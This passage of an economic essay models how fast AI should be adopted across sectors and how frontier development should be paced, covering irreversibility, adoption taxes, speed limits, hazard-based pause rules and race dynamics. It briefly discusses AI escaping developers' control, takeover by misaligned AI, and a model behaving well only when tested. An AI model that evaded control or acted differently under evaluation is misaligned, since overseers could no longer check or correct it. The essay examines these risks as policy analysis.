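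If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent a year, the first sectors switch at about year 9 and the last at about year 59. Faster growth widens the new technology's lead over the old one more quickly, and this is its only effect on the sectors with the least damage. Damage there would only cancel out the new technology's output, so a sector that couldn't switch back would lose just the old technology's output, however fast the new one grows. In the sectors with the most damage, the loss also grows with the technology. At a 4 percent discount rate, the present value of a yearly loss that grows at 2.6 percent is 71 times its first-year amount (1/0.014). At 3.8 percent growth it is 500 times (1/0.002), so those sectors wait until a disaster is very unlikely.

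Acemoglu and Lensman present this as their most surprising result. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption in any given year even falls to zero, because a short delay hardly reduces the total benefits, while a disaster would cause huge losses.

The result is fragile, however, because 3.8 percent is so close to the 4 percent discount rate. At a 5 percent discount rate, a technology growing at 3.8 percent is fully adopted sooner, in about year 32, compared with about year 36 for one growing at 2.6 percent. A government would be unwise to slow a technology just because it is improving quickly when raising the discount rate by one percentage point reverses the advice.

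The version published in 2024 has the same calibration and adoption curves as the working paper, but it corrects a reversed inequality in one proposition. The working paper stated that adoption speeds up if the new technology's growth advantage is above a certain level, but its proof showed that the advantage has to be below that level. The level rises without limit over time, so adoption does eventually accelerate.

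They also moved the small-damage case from the appendix into the main text. If a sector's damage would be less than its output from the new technology, faster growth makes earlier adoption better. The abstract now limits the surprising result to cases of large damage. They add that if the size of the damage is unknown, any chance that it is large justifies a longer delay, even if the average damage is small.

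### What a way back is worth in years

Halving η from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the first switch from about year 18 to about year 12 and the last from about year 43 to about year 34. It raises the share of sectors that should have switched by year 30 from 29 to 73 percent, and output that year would be about 8 percent higher if no disaster had struck.

| Chance of being trapped (η) | First sector switches | Last sector switches |
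|---|---|---|
| 1% | year 1 | year 5 |
| 10% | year 6 | year 22 |
| 25% | year 12 | year 34 |
| 50% | year 18 | year 43 |
| 100% | year 25 | year 53 |

An economy can therefore adopt AI faster if it keeps trained staff, records of earlier work, and contracts that users can end. The value of the agency's fallback was measured in money, but the value of fallbacks across an economy can also be measured by how many years earlier they allow AI to be used.

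The chance of a disaster, μ, and the chance of being trapped, η, appear in the condition only as a product. Halving the initial chance of a disaster from 20 to 10 percent therefore has nearly the same effect as halving η, with the first sector switching at about year 12 and the last at about year 32. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is may never settle on μ, but they can agree on measures that lower η, since these allow faster adoption at any μ and limit the loss if the pessimists are right.

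### Why firms move too fast

A firm that decides for itself uses the same condition as the planner but counts only the damage it would bear. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming that each firm bears the square root of the full damage, measured as a multiple of output, so a firm counts damage of four times output as only twice output. With growth of 2.6 percent, the first firms switch when the planner would choose, because the damage in their sectors equals output and they bear all of it. By year 30, 92 percent of sectors have switched, although the best share is 29 percent. The last sector switches at about year 31 instead of year 43.

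Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI-generated disinformation on social media could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. The sector that ought to wait longest might then switch first, and the total adoption rate would not show this.

*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) gives a reason for excessive speed that doesn't depend on disasters or learning. In the paper, automation displaces the same number of workers at any speed, but fast adoption displaces them within a few years. Retraining programs can take only so many people at once, and some workers who face a long queue permanently stop looking for work. Each firm ignores how displacing its own workers lengthens the queue for other firms' workers, so the market automates faster than is best for society.

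He recommends enlarging the retraining programs and then letting adoption speed up. This resembles lowering η, since both allow a faster pace by making mistakes easier to recover from. But he assumes that nobody who leaves the labor force returns, and he omits most of the gains from automation during the transition, so his model is weak evidence of the problem's size.

### A tax, a sandbox and a speed limit

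Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on using the new technology before any disaster could correct each firm's choice. The right yearly tax on a sector is

τ = μλη × (δ − γ)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)

where γ is the part of the damage δ that the firm bears. The tax is the expected value of the damage that the firm would impose on others by being trapped. It is proportional to η, so a sector that is half as likely to be trapped pays half as much.

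Suppose a sector's damage would be four times output and its firms would bear half of it. With growth of 2.6 percent, the tax in year 30 is 19 percent of the new technology's output, more than the 16 percent gain from switching, so the firms wait. By year 40 the tax has fallen to 12 percent and the gain has risen to 21 percent. The firms also expect to lose 9 percent from their share of the damage. Together the tax and this loss come to about 21 percent, so switching is just worthwhile for the firms, as it is for the planner.

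The tax falls toward zero over time only if λ is higher than the technology's growth rate. Otherwise the possible damage grows faster than people's confidence that no disaster is coming.

In the paper, η is fixed for each sector, but a government could let firms lower their tax by staying able to reverse their adoption of AI. A bank that kept enough loan officers to work without its AI system would pay less tax than one that had dismissed them. Inspectors would have to check that the officers could still do the work, because firms would have a reason to claim a capacity they no longer had.

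A government needs a lot of information to set a different tax for every sector. A single tax for all sectors can delay adoption, but it can't change the order in which firms adopt. It produces the best path only if the sectors that would do the most harm also bear the most damage themselves. If firms would adopt in exactly the reverse of the best order, Acemoglu and Lensman show that the best single tax keeps every sector on the old technology until one date and then lets them all switch. With growth of 2.6 percent, that date is about year 35, when half of the sectors would be using the new technology on the best path.

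They also propose a "regulatory sandbox", which differs from the trial schemes usually called by that name. The government lets sectors with low potential damage adopt freely and bars the others until a set date. Suppose it bars the half of sectors whose damage would be more than three times output, and firms again bear the square root of the damage. Without the ban, these sectors would switch between about years 27 and 31, but they should switch between years 35 and 43. By their formula, the best date to lift the ban is about year 40, when the average barred sector should switch. The ban holds some sectors back too long and releases others slightly too soon, but the authors prove that some such sandbox is always better than leaving firms alone if every firm bears less than the full damage.

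A sandbox requires a rough ranking of sectors by potential harm. Acemoglu and Lensman think governments can produce one, and they cite the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for uses it classifies as high-risk. They recommend updating such rules as the technology improves and society learns more.

Firms may also know things that the regulator doesn't. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a firm that learns about a technology both by waiting and by using it, and may learn more than the regulator from each. The paper recommends an "adaptive speed limit", under which the regulator works out how far she would expand the technology herself at each date, using only what she knows, and forbids the firm to go further. She revises the limit as news arrives.

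They prove that this policy gives the best guarantee against whatever the firm might privately know. In their model, the firm gains more than society from a good technology or suffers less from a bad one, so it is always at least as eager to expand. If it stays below the limit, it has probably seen a bad sign or wants to keep the technology small until it knows more. Both are good reasons for society to go slowly too, so the regulator doesn't need to penalize the firm for doing so. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that a later regulator would have no reason to replace. That matters because governments can rarely bind their successors.

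The speed limit covers a single technology at a single scale, so it can't correct the order in which sectors adopt. It also works only if the firm and society agree on which outcomes are better, even though they weigh them differently. A social media platform that profits from disinformation doesn't meet that condition, and banning that use would be safer than limiting how fast it is adopted.

### Changing how fast society learns

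In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, λ determines both how soon a coming disaster would strike and how fast people learn from its absence. These two effects push in opposite directions on how soon the first sectors should switch. The next table shows them separately, with growth at 2.6 percent and η at 0.5.

| Assumption | First sector switches | Last sector switches |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 5% a year, as in the paper | year 18 | year 43 |
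| λ = 10% | year 17 | year 32 |
| λ = 2.5% | year 15 | year 51 |
| λ = 5%, and clean tests double the speed of learning | year 13 | year 26 |
| λ = 5%, and nobody learns anything | year 37 | never (at most 70% switch) |

Doubling λ hardly changes when adoption starts, because people become confident sooner but each early year is more dangerous. Halving λ makes each year safer, so adoption starts a little earlier, but people stay worried for longer and the last sectors wait until year 51.

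In the fourth row, tests that find nothing reassure people as much as the absence of a disaster does, without making one more likely. Full adoption then comes 17 years sooner, compared with nine or ten years sooner from halving η, so public money for testing could speed up adoption more than almost anything else in the model. The calculation assumes that the tests would have found the harm if it existed, but some harms appear only in use.

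Learning speeds up adoption in this model. Without it, the new technology would have to become much better than the old one before any sector should take the risk, and the sectors where a disaster would do the most damage should never switch. The planner holds a sector back because a disaster this year might trap it in the new technology. The prospect of knowing more next year is not a reason to wait, since a sector can freely leave at any time before a disaster. The paper states that gradual adoption "enables greater learning", but in its model people learn equally fast however many sectors have switched. Gradual adoption helps because fewer sectors are exposed if a disaster happens.

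Gans disputed the assumption that learning doesn't depend on use. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it as a simplification and argue that people can gradually recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. That argument is reasonable when a few sectors already use the technology. But on their best path, nobody uses it for the first 18 years, and if a disaster is coming, it has a 59 percent chance of striking in that time. It is hard to see how a technology that no sector uses could cause mass unemployment or reveal that it would.

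A few early users would solve part of this problem. The paper acknowledges that early adoption might help people learn or might increase the risk, and it leaves experiments in a few sectors to future work. Pilots in sectors that could easily reverse adoption could let society learn during the first two decades without exposing the rest of the economy. Without such pilots, the fifth row of the table may be more accurate than the first.

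### Assumptions about damage and risk

The long delays also depend on the assumption that damage grows as the technology improves. The *Online Appendix* (2024) instead holds the damage in each sector constant. Adoption is then much faster, and a technology that improves faster should spread sooner. The authors think growing damage fits AI better because, for example, disinformation does more harm when its language is more convincing.

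That may be right for misuse, but it fits ordinary mistakes less well. A wrongly refused benefit claim harms the claimant about as much whether the system is old or new. A government would therefore need a separate estimate for each kind of harm, and would have more reason to delay uses that help people deceive or attack others than uses prone to routine errors.

Nobody has measured the range of damage either. If damage in the worst sector were three times output instead of five, the last switch would come at about year 35 instead of year 43. The first switch would still come at year 18, because it depends only on the sector with the least damage.

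Like the claims agency, the planner is risk-neutral. A planner who disliked risk would give a disaster more weight, which favors waiting. She would also care less about extra output in a much richer future, so the overall effect on the pace of adoption is harder to predict. Acemoglu and Lensman cite work by the economist Charles Jones showing that attitudes to risk make a large difference when a technology might cause human extinction.

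They urge caution in interpreting their conclusions and note that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. The figures of 40 and 60 years are best read as illustrations. The direction of η's effect on them is much more reliable, since a higher chance of being trapped delays adoption in every version of the condition.

### How fast firms are adopting now

According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 percent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and between 20 and 23 percent expected to use it within six months. Adoption grew 68 percent in the year to September 2025, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026).

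In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, with growth of 2.6 percent, the best adoption share reaches 18 percent only at about year 26. If year 0 is 2023, when they first published the calibration, no sector should have switched yet, and firms would be more than twenty years ahead of the best path.

Comparing the model with the survey is misleading, because the model counts sectors that have replaced their way of working and the survey counts firms that have used AI for anything. The survey's wording alone makes a large difference. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 from using AI in "producing goods or services" to using it in "any of its business functions". Just before the change became visible in the data, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* put use at 11 percent when weighted by employment, and reported that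 use had fallen sharply at the largest firms. Under the new wording, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, puts use at 18 percent of firms, or 32 percent when weighted by employment.

Other surveys give much higher figures. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries. It found that 69 percent of the firms, and 78 percent of those in the United States, used some form of AI. But the executives used it for only about an hour and a half a week, and about nine in ten firms reported no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years.

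A measure of how deeply firms rely on AI would be closer to the model. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 percent of small businesses in a Goldman Sachs survey used AI, but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations. All the businesses surveyed had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training program and are probably keener on new tools than most, so the 15 percent figure is likely too high for small businesses in general.

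Most current AI use may be easy to abandon. A firm that drafts advertisements with a chatbot can quickly go back to writing them itself, and the fall in use at large firms in late 2025 suggests that some have stopped. If the chance of being trapped is only 1 percent, every sector should switch to AI within about five years, even with a 20 percent chance of a disaster. Rapid adoption of easily abandoned uses is compatible with Acemoglu and Lensman's advice, and a government that slowed it would lose benefits for little gain in safety.

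The order in which sectors adopt AI is harder to judge. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* names information and finance as leading sectors. AI is likely to be profitable early in both, but they also include the platforms that could spread disinformation and the lenders whose mistakes could affect many people at once. The adoption figures give no evidence that the sectors with the least potential harm are going first.

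To tell whether adoption is too fast, a government would need to know how many firms could still do the work without AI, and none of these surveys reports that number. The Census Bureau could ask firms that use AI how long they would need to return to their earlier way of working, and whether they still employ people who know it. Annual answers would give a rough estimate of η for each sector.

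## Setting the pace of frontier AI development

The few companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, could cause people to permanently lose control over AI. Nobody would be able to repair that loss, whereas a school that cannot withdraw an AI system still has people in charge of it. The rollback rate for losing control is zero, which strengthens the case for delay. But delay is also riskier than it was for the claims agency, which faced no danger from the AI system until the agency adopted it. Frontier companies already run powerful models, which can do harm during the wait. A month of delay is therefore worth what people learn in that month, minus the risk they run meanwhile.

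### Why a pause stops only part of the danger

Economists describe this kind of danger as a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, a probability of about 11 percent.

State hazard is the monthly risk of keeping a model of a given capability in use. Step hazard is the risk of each advance to a stronger model, whose properties nobody knows yet, and it is the same whether the advance takes a month or a year. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental work a person can.

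A pause in development stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues because the existing models stay in use. Suppose a company's current model has a state hazard of 0.01 a month and the next advance, which takes six months, has a step hazard of 0.10. Going straight ahead brings a total hazard of 0.16, or a probability of about 15 percent. Pausing for six months first raises the total to 0.22, or about 20 percent, if the company learns nothing during the pause. The pause is worthwhile only if it produces research that removes more than three eighths of the 0.16 still to come.

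Slowing down has the same problem. A slower company takes the same steps but spends more months with each model along the way.

### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep monthly risk below a ceiling and to keep development from falling too far behind schedule. His numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group expects a company moving at full speed to take 18 months to get from an AI that can do all software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. It puts the chance of catastrophe over those 18 months at 75 percent.

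In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power, or compute, among customers, research to make models more capable, and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, and the hazard at any moment is

(state hazard + step hazard per unit of progress × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one. The ceiling is 4.92 percent a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Under the deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

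The link between the two promises is the time that safety research takes:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. This is about 57 times the ceiling, so the company needs 5.8 halvings.
2. A month of safety research at the usual level, which is 5 percent of compute, removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Giving safety research all the compute makes it only 2.74 times as fast, because returns diminish. One halving then takes 2.9 months.
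3. The company therefore needs at least 17.2 months of research, calculated before rounding.
4. The regulator allows 30 months, which is the original 18 plus a delay of 12.

The 17.2 months fit into the 30 if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less than 0.57 times as productive, the company needs more than 30 months, and no policy can keep both promises. The true threshold is higher, because a company that puts all its compute into safety never develops the final model.

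In Gan's workable plan, which he calls "learn-then-replay", the company does only safety research for a year, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, one year late. Because compute doubles every six months in the model, capability research that would have taken half of the company's compute a year earlier now takes an eighth, and the rest goes to safety research. The plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed.

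At that level, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with 75 percent at full speed, but that figure assumes the higher productivity. By his formulas, full speed with the less productive research would carry a risk of about 88 percent. With the higher productivity, the plan leaves a risk of 2 percent.

Customers would get nothing for 30 months. They would lose all the value of the services over two years and 13 percent of it over five years, since most of the five-year value comes after the final model arrives. Gan doesn't weigh these losses against the risk. If a catastrophe also ended the services, and research were as productive as assumed, customers could expect about 25 percent of the full five-year value at full speed and about 85 percent under the plan. A company that had to earn money during the 30 months would still find the plan very hard to follow.

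The ceiling alone gives weak protection. A hazard held at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The plan's chance is only 8 percent because its hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end. A regulator should therefore limit the total hazard over the whole period as well as the monthly hazard.

### Judgments, not measurements

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of losing control, so Gan infers it from two of the AI Futures Project's judgments. The project puts the risk at 75 percent at full speed, and at about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats that arrangement as a 12-month pause at the start. The 8.3 percent a month is the rate that would make such a pause lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent.

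The conclusion depends on the second judgment. If the AI Futures Project had said 50 percent instead of 40, Gan's formulas would give a minimum of about 22 months of research under the same ceiling. At 60 percent, the minimum would be about 32 months, and the two promises would be incompatible. A forecaster could easily give any of these three estimates.

The first judgment is just as uncertain. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, at 25 percent by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent and safety research were equally productive, meeting the same ceiling would take 10.5 months of research. At 10 percent it would take about six. So people who accept Gan's method but estimate the risk differently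 can still disagree about whether a year's delay is far too short or longer than necessary.

In his scenario, the most helpful thing to measure is the productivity of safety research. If the regulator could be sure that it is at least as high as assumed, the cheapest version of the plan would need only 7.5 months of initial research and would cost 4.1 percent of five-year service value instead of 13 percent. Evidence about productivity is therefore worth nearly 9 percent of that value if it arrives before the regulator chooses the rule.

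This is closer to the agency's quasi-option value than the year of safety research is. The agency waited to find out whether to adopt the system at all, whereas Gan's company always resumes development, and the delay helps because safety research makes the next model less dangerous. His results therefore cover the protection gained from delay and leave out the further value of discovering that development should stop.

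### When a month of delay pays

Gan gives a rule for judging a short pause. If m is the share of later hazard that a month of research removes, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of the current model, the month is worth

m × A − w

At the start of the 18 months, A is 1.386 (the total hazard that gives a 75 percent probability), m is 0.086 and w is about 0.002, so a month of delay reduces the total hazard by 0.117. Later delays help less because less hazard lies ahead for the research to reduce and the current model is more dangerous. By month 15.9, another month of delay at the usual level of safety research does more harm than good.

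Moving the compute freed by the pause into safety research makes learning 2.16 times as fast and keeps pausing worthwhile until month 16.7, compared with month 14.8 if the company gives all of that compute to customers.

Three quarters of the danger in Gan's scenario comes in the last three months, so a company that waits for clear signs of danger may pause too late for the delay to help. But Gan assumes the company must keep its newest model running. For a pause in month 17, extra safety research removes about 0.12 of hazard a month, while running the current model adds about 0.18. If the company could avoid half of that 0.18 by going back to an older model, the pause would be worthwhile again. Being able to withdraw a model makes a late pause more useful, even though nobody can undo a catastrophe.

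Waiting to pause can also make sense if stronger models make better subjects, or better assistants, for safety research. Gan tests a case where safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months and half of the early knowledge is out of date by the end. The best 12-month pause then begins in month 9, but it still leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start. In this case, the start date matters much less than whether the company pauses at all.

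A pause can reduce risk even if research achieves nothing. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, because compute keeps growing and the company later moves through the most dangerous levels more quickly. This result assumes that each step carries the same risk at any speed. If faster steps are riskier, the compute left unused during the pause could make its end more dangerous.

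### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In Gan's model, the regulator has to choose a rule before knowing how well safety research works. If that research proved a quarter as productive as assumed, Gan's ceiling would delay development by 52 months, and a later government would probably abandon it. The adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend avoids this problem because the regulator revises it as evidence arrives.

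Suppose an operator would collect all the gains from the claims system but bear only a tenth of the losses. Handing over every office now would be worth 10 + 80 − 4 = 86 to the operator, compared with 80 for waiting for conclusive trials, so it would act at once. The regulator, who counts the whole loss, would allow no handovers this year and lift the limit next year if the trials went well. If the trials missed a problem that the operator knew about, the operator would still hold back, because it would lose 20 from a bad system. The regulator would then benefit from the operator's knowledge without having to obtain it.

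The limit also deals with harm that appears only after enough time at a given scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow new evidence to change the meaning of earlier results, so a model that seemed safe when it was small may look worse in hindsight. Unlike most mathematical work of this kind, their analysis doesn't assume that using a technology and waiting give independent information.

They show that the result survives if waiting also gives people time to reduce the danger, for example through safety research or new laws. Their model assumes that a larger technology is at least as hard to make safe as a smaller one, which is a second reason to keep the limit low. The model leaves out step hazard, since harm in each period depends only on how far the technology has already gone. The technology cannot shrink, so stopping doesn't end the harm. The model also leaves out competing companies and countries.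 It gives a good reason to revise limits as evidence arrives, but a regulator setting an actual number would still have to guess at the same risks as Gan.

### Bostrom's case against long delay

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks such AI could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging. Deaths during a delay are an irreversible loss that Gan's model leaves out.

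He first compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years, because everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching then raises average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the same calculation would give 33 percent. The 97 percent threshold depends almost entirely on how much longer people would live, and it doesn't mean that such a risk would be acceptable.

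Like the simple NPV test, this comparison leaves out the choice of waiting, which Bostrom considers next. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and g the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of the launch. On these assumptions, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + g)

With his life expectancies, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. The formula gives the following waits for a launch that would initially carry a 50 percent risk.

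| Share of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 2% | none |
| 5% | about 9 years |
| 10% | about 9 years |
| 50% | about 4 years |
| 90% | under 2 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety work achieves little, and a short wait is enough if that work achieves a lot. Bostrom similarly finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and progress is slow.

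The argument is therefore a weak objection to a one-year delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, less than 1 percent of those alive. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, a one-year delay that lowers its probability by more than one percentage point saves more people than it loses, even if AI would have prevented all of those deaths. In Gan's scenario, a year of research lowers the probability by far more than that.

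In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who also counts future generations would accept much longer delays to reduce the risk of extinction, and Bostrom notes that his own earlier work reached that conclusion. In a preface to the forum version, he adds that judging the best date overall would require considering other factors too. A reader on the forum LessWrong still worried that people would quote the paper as a general case for speed. The reply was that the interests of existing people may be one component of a more plausible view, and that working out what they imply is worthwhile.

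Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until AGI is technically possible and then pausing briefly before full deployment. A pause then would let researchers study the system they intend to release. In Gan's terms, the recommendation depends on whether a finished but unreleased system has a low state hazard. If the system could escape its developers' control before release, the pause would come at the most dangerous time.

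### How a rival shrinks the value of waiting

Gan's 12-month deadline represents competition from a rival country. The AI Futures Project thinks this rival is four to eight months behind the leader and would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The less delay the rival allows, the more productive safety research has to be. It must be at least 0.57 times as productive as assumed with a 12-month delay, 0.72 times with six months, and 0.96 times with none. The model leaves out the risk that the rival itself causes a catastrophe. If the rival would be less careful, losing the lead would be worse than the deadline implies. The leader could wait longer if the rival would pause too.

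*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two countries that could each deploy AGI, where the loser of the race gets almost nothing and both suffer if the AI escapes control. Suppose deployment costs 1, and the AI is equally likely to work safely or to escape control, which would mean a loss of 10 for each country. If the prize for winning is worth 6, the country that deploys first can expect 3 − 5 − 1 = −3, and the other can expect −5. Each would rather be first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes where countries race despite an expected loss, which here is between 2 and 12. If the loss from a catastrophe were 100 instead of 10, the region would run from 2 to 102. The larger loss does not discourage either country from racing, because each expects to bear it whichever one deploys.

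That result holds only if a country that waits expects its rival to deploy immediately and at the same risk. If the rival would also wait, or would use the time to make its system safer, the shared loss no longer cancels out and the value of waiting returns. Tan cites a model by Abraham and colleagues in which countries that have not yet started racing can cooperate if the danger is greater than the advantage of being first. He proposes holding the country that deploys liable for the damage, or sharing the prize. In the example, giving the loser about 45 percent of the prize would close the suicide region. Either remedy would be hard to enforce against a country that has just won control of such a powerful technology.

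### The pauses and proposals of 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published several options for slowing the leading American companies. Gan tested versions of them under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works.

| Rule | Change in the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research | falls by 15 to 71 points |
| A 12-month pause in capability research, with the freed compute going to safety | falls by 21 to 68 points |
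| Companies may use only older models for AI research | between a rise of 12 points and a fall of 36 |
| A ceiling on monthly risk | between a rise of 24 points and a fall of 74 |

The last two rules can do harm because they slow a company late, when the models it already runs are dangerous. The ceiling also requires somebody to measure the risk every month, and there is no reliable way to do it. A regulator can check compute more easily, though companies could label capability research as safety research. On this evidence, an early pause with a required research program is the safest choice of the four. But the evidence comes from one model, and the AI Futures Project's own version of the pause would give the freed compute to customers, which halves the usual rate of learning.

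In September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Gan's summary, Amodei argues that slower progress could allow a year or two for testing and for research on making models follow their developers' intentions and understanding what happens inside them. Gan's scenario calls for a delay of about that length. Amodei also thinks today's models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If so, companies can keep serving customers while they catch up on safety. If the company in Gan's scenario started with a year of research, and safety research were only slightly more productive than Gan assumes, it could return safety to its usual 5 percent of compute and would lose 4.7 percent of five-year service value. But if better models keep making the research more productive, that is a reason to pause later.

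In February, by contrast, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, according to *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026). Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued. The old commitment resembled the agency's best plan, which is to wait until the evidence passes a threshold and then act. Dropping it removed a point at which the company would have had to consider whether to continue.

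Kaplan's argument is partly right, because one company's pause does not reduce the others' step hazard, but it does remove the company's own. If three companies contributed equally to the 75 percent risk in Gan's scenario and one left the race, the risk would fall to about 60 percent, as long as the others did not speed up. Safety research that the company published during a pause could also lower the others' risk.

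In the pause that OpenAI described in July, the company took its model for long tasks out of internal use, which reduced the state hazard from that model. A halt in training would have reduced step hazard instead. OpenAI also learned from the model's failures, which it turned into tests. It is harder to judge what the company gave up by pausing, but a company that stops using one model can keep working with its others. Anthropic similarly limited exposure without giving up much when it restricted the release of Claude Mythos in April. This is close to Bostrom's recommendation of a quick advance followed by a slow release.

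A government could require such pauses by ordering companies to wait a set time between finishing a model and releasing it. Qi argues that this would backfire because companies race to be first. If they must freeze a model when they submit it for review, they will submit it earlier and release a worse one. But under Qi's assumptions about profits, a delay that applies to every company reduces the leader's and the follower's profits by the same proportion. Companies should therefore submit the model on the date they would otherwise have released it, and it should come out later and no worse. The delay is still wasteful under these assumptions, because nobody improves anything during it.

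Qi finds that a minimum standard of quality works better, since a company can then release a model as soon as it is good enough. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach for high-risk systems, but the bodies writing its technical standards have repeatedly fallen behind. Until they finish, companies don't know what evidence would be sufficient, so the standard works like a delay of unknown length. Qi's paper is a preliminary draft that no journal has reviewed. Qi also assumes that companies become safer simply by taking longer, so the paper can't show whether real companies would use the time well.

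Companies could make any pause more informative by running the same tests on the same model at the start and the end. If a model ignored its instructions in 8 percent of test runs before a three-month pause and in 4 percent afterwards, its failure rate would have halved in three months, about the fastest improvement in Gan's scenario. This would be weak evidence about the chance of losing control, since a model might behave well only when it is being tested, but it would be better than deriving the rate of improvement from two forecasters' guesses. If several pauses produced no improvement, regulators would know that delay alone was making the danger worse.
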